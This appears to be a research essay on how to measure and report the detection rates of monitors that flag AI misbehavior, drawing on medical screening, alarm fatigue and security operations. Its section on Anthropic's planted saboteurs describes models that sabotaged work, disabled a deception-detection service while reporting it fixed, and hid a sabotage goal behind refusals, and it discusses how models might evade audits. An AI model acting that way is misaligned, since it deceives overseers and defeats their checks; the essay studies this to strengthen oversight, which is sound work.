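These experiments mostly measure how people look at images. A transcript reviewer reads for minutes, can search the text and may have to write down a reason, so the effect probably won't be the same size. Reviewers may still require more evidence before they flag something, because that tendency comes from expecting to find nothing. In the test closest to transcript review, each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common.

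Rarity can also lead reviewers to flag too much. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares the tendency to miss rare things with the tendency to widen the definition of something as it becomes rarer. Reviewers who rarely see sabotage might start to count sloppy work as sabotage, especially if they never learn which of their verdicts were right.

One remedy is to plant known cases among the real ones and tell reviewers afterward whether they caught them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, found that this helped people search for a letter T among Ls. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it was planted, so planting cases of data theft might do little to help reviewers detect sabotaged research. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did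 not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Planted transcripts would still be useful for measuring how often reviewers recognize misbehavior.

### Alarm fatigue

A person who hears too many false alarms may respond slowly or stop responding. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on 551 hours of filmed care by 38 nurses at a children's hospital. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, and only 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) called for action. Even that low precision is about 14 times the single monitor's.

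The nurses were selective about which alarms they ignored. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, they responded in 1.2 minutes when an alarm indicated a potentially lethal heart rhythm. But response times rose by 15% for every hour of a shift, which would double them in five hours if the increase compounds.

An experiment can vary the number of alarms while keeping the patients' condition the same. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after mannequins in a simulator. Half of the participants received 18 alarms, eight of which needed action. The other half received the same eight and three others. With 18 alarms, participants addressed 68.9% and handled 9.5% of those incorrectly. With 11, they addressed 86.7% and handled 2.6%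 of those incorrectly.

The lower response rate may not be a failure, since people who ignored only unimportant alarms would also have scored lower with 18. The higher error rate is more worrying, because it concerns alarms that participants tried to handle. It suggests that removing useless alarms helps people handle the rest better.

Nurses respond to alarms while doing other work, and much of the danger comes from responding late. Their experience probably applies best to engineers who have to approve an agent's actions while working on something else. People who review transcripts full-time don't have other work competing for their attention, though they too can tire over a shift.

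Analysts in security operations centers, who watch an organization's computers for attacks, do work closer to transcript review. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of alarms were false but said "we still have to look at them".

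Many of these alarms were "benign triggers", which the analysts distinguished from false alarms because the tool had correctly matched its pattern, even though the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. AI monitors will have the same trouble with an agent that deletes files because its user asked it to. A reviewer can't dismiss such an alert without finding out what the user wanted, which may take longer than reading the flagged action.

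Interviews can't show how many attacks the analysts missed, but Alahmadi and colleagues describe a failure at the retailer Target in 2013. A new detection tool spotted the attackers' software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The researchers suggest that skepticism about the tool may have contributed. By contrast, some interviewees said that analysts who served outside customers reported too much because they were afraid of missing something.

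Reviewers may also reach correct verdicts for weak reasons. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a security center reviewed real alarms from their own workplace. Their verdicts were right in 83% of cases, but they could rarely justify them correctly. That would be a serious weakness in reviewing AI transcripts, because a developer needs to know what the model did and why before deciding whether to withdraw it.

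### Ranking alerts within a review budget

When a team can't review every alert, how it chooses which ones to review can matter more than the quality of its monitors. If the 1,000 reviewers pick 36,000 alerts at random from the single monitor's million, they will see about 11 of the day's 500 misbehaving transcripts, compared with about 4 if they pick the same number at random from the five monitors' 4.8 million. Pooling has raised the detection rate from 60% to 99% but cut the number of misbehaving transcripts that people see by about two-thirds.

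The result is very different if reviewers start with the transcripts that the most monitors flagged. The table assumes that the five monitors are independent.

| Monitors that flagged the transcript | Misbehaving transcripts per day | Harmless transcripts per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 39 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 130 | 39 |
| 3 | 173 | 3,840 |
| 2 | 115 | 188,000 |
| 1 | 38 | 4.6 million |

The first three rows contain about 340 misbehaving transcripts and 3,900 harmless ones, which 117 people could review in a day. If the other reviewers worked on transcripts with two flags, they would find about 19 more misbehaving ones. The team would then find roughly 360 of the 500 cases (72%), compared with 4 when the same staff used the same monitors but chose transcripts at random.

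Detection within a review budget is the share of all misbehavior that appears among the alerts people have time to review. In this example, it is 0.7% if reviewers choose alerts at random and 72% if they follow the ranking, while the pooled detection rate is 99% either way. A monitor scores higher on this measure by ranking real cases high enough for people to review them.

The ranking works so well here because independent monitors rarely agree on a false alarm. Suppose that 0.1% of harmless transcripts, such as authorized security tests, set off all five monitors. These 50,000 transcripts would fill the top of the list, and 1,000 reviewers would see only about 28 transcripts with misbehavior a day. A team that knew the cause could move authorized tests to a separate queue, but a misbehaving agent could then hide among them.

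The order of review should also depend on severity. An alert with a 1% chance of being irreversible sabotage may deserve review before one that almost certainly shows an AI falsely claiming to have finished a task. A team could rank alerts by the probability of misbehavior multiplied by the harm it would do, though both numbers would be rough guesses. Any ranking still leaves some alerts unread, and checking a small random sample of these is a weak safeguard when misbehavior is rare. If one in 3,300 is real, a sample of 100 has only a 3% chance of containing a real case.

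### AI triage and its misses

An AI second stage can shorten the queue, though perhaps not by enough. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security alerts, reports that its agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents and escalated 85 of 319 false alarms. Applied to the single monitor's alerts, those rates would keep 291 of the 300 catches and reduce the million false alerts to about 266,000. The company would still need 7,400 reviewers, because almost all the alerts reaching the second stage are false and it would send 27% of those on to people.

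Better models recognize more false alarms. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-4o-mini recognized only 32 of 50 false alarms in one dataset and 14 of 30 in another, while GPT-5 recognized nearly all of them and kept a high detection rate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of five representative approaches, argues that whether an AI agent can triage alerts also depends on how its reasoning is organized. It notes that existing automated approaches have not reliably kept both missed attacks and unnecessary escalations low.

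An AI's verdict can also change what the human reviewer sees in a case. In October 2026, Antipov reported that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without the hint. The figure probably comes from a randomized trial at Microsoft, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In that trial, 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided, a second saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's triage agent, and a third read the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved.

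The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and supplying a plausible explanation. Each analyst received one malicious email whose verdict had been changed to "safe". Of the analysts who saw the false verdict, 46% missed the email (roughly 26 of 56), compared with 17% of those working unaided (roughly 9 of 52).

The "safe" label also prevented mistakes. It lowered the analysts' false positive rate from 35% to 14%, while lowering their detection rate from 83% to 54%. The drop in both rates looks more like a stricter threshold for flagging emails than a loss of skill, and it was partly reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "safe" verdicts were right. A "malicious" label made no clear difference, and analysts cleared the harmless emails the agent had wrongly flagged about as often as the unaided group did.

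In normal use, Microsoft's product closes the emails that it judges safe without showing them to anyone. Bono favors this because analysts usually agree with the agent anyway. On the original emails, it gave analysts 6.5 times as many real catches per minute, and 83% of that gain came from leaving out the emails that the agent considered safe. The saving is real, but people who saw a false "safe" verdict still caught 54% of the attacks, and they can't catch any in emails they never see. With the agent's detection rate set at 80%, the combined system caught 70% of malicious emails and unaided analysts caught 79%, a difference that could be chance. (Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.)

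For AI misbehavior, closing such cases automatically may be unavoidable, since nobody can read a million alerts a day. Any misbehavior the filter misses has to count in full against the end-to-end detection rate. A company could still have people read some of the closed cases, but the trial suggests it should hide the AI's verdict until they have formed their own.

Medical experts who did form their own view first seem to have followed bad advice less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% can't be compared directly with Bono's 46%, because the 560 assessments include ones in which the AI's advice was right.

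The effort required to act on an alert also affects how well people review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If a reviewer can dismiss an alert with one click but has to write a report to escalate it, the software encourages dismissing alerts about real misbehavior.

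People don't always defer to an AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant in a working security center. In all seven cases where the assistant directly contradicted the analyst, it had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the case as benign. The AI was clearly wrong in only one, where it misread a case about a harmless address-lookup service. In some of the others, the security system had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts saw no need to act. Comparing the AI's verdicts with the analysts' can't reveal attacks that both judged benign.

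### Anthropic's overt saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues tested a combination of an AI filter, a ranking and a person with very little time. Together, the person and an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs among five models, while the agent alone would have exposed only one.

All five were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To create the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage that work, deleted the instructions and the model's private planning from the transcripts, and trained on what remained. The instructions were to do as much damage as possible for one saboteur and to be subtle for the other two, but both of those sometimes sabotaged openly. One of these two was also trained on invented documents about Claude turning against Anthropic.

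The auditing agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations. It scored and summarized every conversation, then produced average scores and a report for each model. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which was which. At ten minutes per transcript, two hours is enough to read 12 of the roughly 10,500.

The averages and reports exposed the most destructive saboteur. In one conversation, it had to repair a crashing service that checks AI outputs for signs of deception. It emptied the service's lists of warning signs so that it would no longer detect anything, then said the problem was fixed.

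The other two saboteurs had average scores similar to the harmless models', and the reports on them did not flag them as saboteurs. The agent had nearly always scored and summarized their individual acts of sabotage correctly, but the evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of conversations. If 10 of 2,100 conversations score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is less than 0.05. In this test, all five models also behaved oddly in many other conversations, which hid the difference further.

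Bowman found the missing evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores, including those the agent had rated as bizarre. In one, a saboteur correctly refused an unauthorized request, but wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and that refusing might earn it trust. Bowman estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and a less than 50% chance for each harmless model.

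Reading the top of the list worked because a few clear acts of sabotage are enough to identify a model as a saboteur. If a single alarming conversation had been enough, one harmless model would have been wrongly identified too, because it gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman looked for other clear examples from the harmless models and found none.

The test was harder than a real audit in one way, because the two harmless models misbehaved much more than the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compared with that model, the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. The test was easier in other ways. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model that only does slightly worse work than it could would be much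 harder to catch, because each transcript would look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which Anthropic's auditing agents have not yet done effectively. A model that recognized the audit and behaved well throughout might leave no high-scoring conversations for a person to read.

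## What should a report of a detection rate contain?

Since 2003, medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting the accuracy of diagnostic tests, called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items. Researchers must state what the test is for, how they found their patients and what result counts as positive, including whether they chose that threshold in advance. They must also explain how they established who really had the disease, and whether the people who decided this had seen the test results. The report needs a table of test results against true diagnoses, confidence intervals, and a diagram that accounts for every patient.

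These details matter because, as Bossuyt and colleagues point out, a medical test's detection and false positive rates change with how patients present and which tests they have already had. A monitor's rates also change with the agents it checks and the filters applied before it.

Monitoring has no equivalent checklist. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write that the field still lacks a standardized procedure for searching AI transcripts, so they propose one. Most of STARD would apply directly to monitors, but a report on monitors must also address pooling, units of counting, coverage and limited review time.

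### One test, several detection rates

Suppose a developer announces "99% detection" of sabotage. It tested monitors A, B and C on 300 transcripts with sabotage and 10,000 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| Monitors that flagged the transcript | Sabotage | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 150 | 2 |
| A and B | 45 | 8 |
| A and C | 30 | 10 |
| B and C | 24 | 10 |
| A only | 21 | 180 |
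| B only | 15 | 240 |
| C only | 12 | 350 |
| None | 3 | 9,200 |

This overlap table is enough to work out the rates under any alarm rule:

| Alarm rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 82% | 2.0% |
| B alone | 78% | 2.6% |
| C alone | 72% | 3.7% |
| A or B | 95% | 4.5% |
| Any of the three | 99% | 8.0% |
| At least two of the three | 83% | 0.3% |

The report should state the alarm rule and the unit of counting, and confirm that the developer chose both before the test. A developer that chooses the rule after seeing these results can pick the one with the highest detection rate, which is partly luck, just as the best score among many prompts is. The report should also give the detection rate and the false positive rate for the same rule and unit. For example, "99% detection with 2% false positives" would be misleading here because it combines the whole group's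 detection rate with monitor A's false positive rate.

Combining rates that are based on different units causes similar trouble. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an AI judge with human reviewers of a working customer agent. The judge caught 22% of problems in one batch and about 0% in another, but the batches used different units, such as recurring patterns and single defects. The study therefore gives no precise combined rate and concludes only that the judge caught well under a quarter of the problems.

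A report should give each monitor's rates alone and what each adds to the others, so that readers don't credit a weak monitor with the group's result. The rows with a single flag show what the group would lose without each monitor. Without C, the group would catch 12 fewer cases and raise 350 fewer false alarms. If the report gave only the 99%, nobody outside the company could tell that C contributes so little.

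The table also lets readers try rules that the developer didn't consider. Requiring two flags catches slightly more than A alone, with 30 false alarms instead of 200. A rule found this way needs a fresh test, but readers couldn't find it without the overlaps. Medical studies often omit even the simplest version of such a table. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of AI that detects breathing problems from sound, found that many studies gave too few figures to reconstruct one.

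### Thresholds, labels and missing cases

A developer should set the alert threshold, like the prompt, on data separate from the test set. The false positive rate on the test may still differ from the intended one if the two sets aren't similar enough. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, to evaluate monitors that read a model's activations. For the three main monitors, thresholds meant to keep the false positive rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. The report should give both the intended and the measured false positive rate.

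The report should also name the agents tested. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an AI judge's error rates depend on the transcripts it reads, so they can't in general be carried over from one agent to another. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

The detection rate can't be more reliable than the labels used to calculate it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A developer should explain how it decided which transcripts contained misbehavior, and whether the people labeling them had seen the monitor's verdicts. Labelers who had seen them might have agreed with the monitor's mistakes, which would make both its detection rate and its false positive rate look better.

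Excluded cases can also change a result. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) planned 300 runs of a method for estimating how many actions are missing from an agent's logs, but excluded 23, apparently in most cases because the laptop was asleep or low on battery. The method's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the remaining 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro also reports the figure with the excluded runs counted as failures, which is 90%. A developer could likewise report two detection rates, one that leaves out transcripts the monitor refused to read or that were too long for it, and one that counts them as misses.

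The remaining items connect the test to real use. Suppose the developer's systems produce a million transcripts a day, 100 of them with sabotage, and the monitors read 90% of the transcripts. The report should state this coverage so that readers don't apply the 99% detection rate to the transcripts that no monitor reads. If sabotage is equally common in the transcripts the monitors read and those they don't, they read 90 cases and flag 89 of them, along with about 72,000 harmless transcripts. The precision is then 0.12%.

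The developer has to state the base rate it assumed for that calculation, here 1 in 10,000. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) sets the same requirement for tools that detect AI-written text in academic publishing, because the two error rates alone don't determine how likely a flag is to be correct. It also recommends tests with people who know about the detector and try to evade it.

Finally, detection within the review budget counts only the catches that people have time to read. If people can review 3,000 alerts a day and start with transcripts that at least two monitors flagged, they will see about 75 of the day's 100 cases of misbehavior, along with 2,900 harmless transcripts.

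### How much can a test without misses prove?

A monitor that misses nothing in a test may still miss cases in real use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If a monitor misses nothing in 30 tests, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. With no misses in 300 tests, it could be as high as about 1%. Medical researchers use the rule when a trial finds no side effects, since, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains, that result doesn't show that the drug is free of them.

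The usual error bars are misleading when a monitor catches every case, because the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is then zero however few cases were tested. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. To show with 95% confidence that a detection rate is at least 99%, a developer would need 299 independent cases with no misses, or 473 with one miss.

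The same arithmetic limits claims about false alarms. Gao shows that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false positives below 5% with 95% confidence. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. One of Gao's tests had only 23 such cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold and did not report the resulting lack of alarms as a false positive rate of zero.

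All of these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. Developers often make a large test set by varying a few scenarios, for example by changing the names, files and wording of a task. If a monitor catches one version, it will probably catch the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which perfectly correlated questions count as a single observation.

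Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also recommends. If each scenario has m variants and their results have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of tests = n / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

With 300 tests made from 10 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 19. No misses would then allow a miss rate of about 14%, compared with 1% for 300 independent tests. With perfect correlation, only the 10 scenarios count, and the bound rises to 26%. (For samples this small, these are exact values, because 3/n is slightly too high.)

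A test without misses also provides no information about ρ, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios and ignore the variants. If there are some misses, a developer can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing scenarios at random, with all their variants, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

### Estimating what every monitor missed

In real use, nobody knows how many cases escaped all the monitors, but the overlap between the cases two monitors catch can help estimate that number. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked. Software engineers have long used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects inspectors missed.

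Suppose monitor A finds 60 real cases, monitor B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. B found 30 of A's 60, or half. If B is equally good at finding the cases that A missed, its 50 finds are half of all cases, so there are 100. Together the monitors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80, which means they missed 20. A shortcut gives the same answer:

missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both = 30 × 20 / 30 = 20

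The estimate is imprecise even if its assumptions hold. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a small-sample formula that adds 1 to each count. Here that formula gives a total of 99 cases, with a 95% interval from about 84 to 115, so the monitors could have missed from 4 to 35 cases. People also have to confirm the flags before the estimate is made, because false alarms that only one monitor raises would make it too high.

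If two monitors tend to miss the same cases, an estimate of the total based on the overlap between their detections will be too low. Suppose there are 200 cases, 100 of which neither monitor can detect. Of the other 100, one monitor finds 60 and the other finds 50, with 30 found by both. The estimated total is then 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 cases. Together the monitors found 80, so the estimate implies that they missed 20, but they actually missed 120.

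This can happen even when the monitors have no complete blind spot. Suppose there are 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and two monitors each catch 95% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones. Each monitor finds 120 cases, and about 96 or 97 of these are found by both. The formula gives an estimate of about 6 cases missed by both monitors, but the true number is about 56. The estimate is too low because both monitors catch most of the easy cases, and the resulting large overlap makes it seem that few cases are left.

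The formula can be checked against real data from Gosmar and Dahl's Sentinel Agents tests, because their corpus contained exactly 500 attacks. Gemma 4 caught every attack that the text patterns caught, so the formula gives an estimate of zero attacks missed by both, when the true number was 81. For the text patterns and Qwen3, the estimate is 37 and the true number was 252.

Monitors that specialize in different cases cause the opposite error, an overestimate of the total. The text patterns and the behavioral check caught none of the same attacks, so the simple formula divides by zero. The small-sample version estimates about 3,800 attacks in total, more than seven times the real number.

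For language models, shared misses are the greater concern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labeled the same items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the design effect formula the nine are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

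A third monitor can reveal some of the dependence between the other two, but not a blind spot that all three share. Theodoro's experiments suggest looking for a different kind of evidence. When two activity logs failed during the same outages, the estimates were on average 54 actions too low, and the interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the final state of the files and messages raised that number to 269. For AI misbehavior, a developer could compare what a transcript monitor caught with problems that employees found in the finished work.

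Even this works only if the second source is as likely to reveal the cases the first missed as those it caught. In simulations where that assumption failed, Theodoro's intervals contained the true number as little as 19% of the time, with no warning in the output. An estimate from similar monitors is best reported as a rough minimum. If it suggests that many cases escaped, the developer should worry, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few did.

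### Why AUROC isn't enough

Two monitors can have the same AUROC even if one is much more useful for finding rare misbehavior. Suppose two monitors both have an AUROC of 0.75. The first scores half of all misbehaving transcripts above every harmless one, and scores the other half no differently from harmless transcripts. The second tends to score all misbehaving transcripts slightly higher than harmless ones, so the scores of the two groups form overlapping bell curves.

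| False positive rate | Detection rate of the first | Detection rate of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 50.1% | 1.6% |

In the earlier example of 50 million transcripts a day, even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 50,000 false alerts a day. At that false positive rate, the first monitor would catch 250 of the 500 misbehaving transcripts and the second would catch eight. Developers of misalignment classifiers should report detection rates at several low false positive rates, such as 5%, 1% and 0.1%. They should also plot detection rate against false positive rate on logarithmic axes, so that readers can see how the classifier performs when false positives are rare.

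Gao found a similar gap in practice. One of the AgentDojo monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hidden instructions at least once in ten attempts. A reader could not tell this from the AUROC. The monitor also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was stricter than intended, and a looser one might have caught some of the cases.

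Choosing monitors by AUROC can favor one that does worse at the threshold you plan to use. When Gao trained a refusal-predicting monitor to do well at false positive rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% threshold, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result was exploratory, and a version aimed at 5% did worse than the original.

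AUROC is still a reasonable way to discard poor monitors early in a project, before anyone knows how many alerts people can review. It uses every case, so it is less noisy than a detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, which in a test with 1,000 harmless transcripts depends on the single highest score among them. But AUROC shouldn't be the only figure in a claim about a working system.

A detection rate can be more informative when it is compared with the rate for a simple alternative. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, then compared how many harmful prompts the monitors flagged and the model refused. The monitors caught no more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did.

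### When to report the pooled rate

A team that will examine every flag has good reason to report the pooled rate first. After a serious incident, investigators might search a few thousand transcripts with every monitor they have and read everything that any of them flags. False alarms then take time to read, but they don't stop investigators from reaching the real cases. It makes sense to report the amount of reading alongside the pooled rate. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool that picks out unusual agent behavior for people to judge, measures how many actions a person has to examine before finding a real problem.

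The pooled rate also helps show whether a behavior can be detected at all. If five monitors each catch a different fifth of sabotage and raise few false alarms, the evidence is present in every transcript, and it may be possible to build a single monitor that finds it. If all five together catch only 60%, the rest may leave no trace in the transcripts, and better prompts probably won't help. In the sabotage audits, the pooled results showed that 14 of the 33 planted flaws could be found.

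One reason not to publish everything is that details of coverage and overlap could help an AI, or a person misusing one, find gaps in the monitoring. A developer could publish the main rates and give the full tables to an outside evaluator, though readers would then have to trust the evaluator. Having a checklist also doesn't guarantee that reports will follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of ultrasound in emergency care reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 STARD items.

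### "99% detection" in full

The developer with three monitors could replace its claim with the statement below. Two details are new. The 300 sabotage transcripts were five variants of each of 60 scenarios, and the developer tested its reviewers by planting 50 cases among their alerts.

> Before the test, we decided that a transcript counts as detected if any of our three monitors flags it, and we set the thresholds on separate data. The monitors flagged 297 of 300 transcripts in which we had told a model to sabotage its work (99%; 95% interval 92% to 99.9%, counting the variants of a scenario as one test). They also flagged 800 of 10,000 harmless transcripts (8.0%; 7.5% to 8.5%). We excluded no transcripts, and the models had no information about the monitors. Alone, the monitors detected 82%, 78% and 72% of the sabotage, with false positive rates of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.7%. We have published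 a table of their overlaps. In real use, the monitors read 90% of our million transcripts a day. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains sabotage, both in the traffic they read and in the rest, they raise about 72,000 alerts a day, of which 0.12% are real. If sabotage is ten times rarer, 0.012% are real. We can review 3,000 alerts a day, and we decided before the test to start with those from at least two monitors. At the higher base rate, the 3,000 alerts we review include about 75 of the day's 100 cases. Our reviewers recognized 40 of the 50 cases we planted (80%; 67% to 89%), so we expect them to find about 60% of all sabotage.
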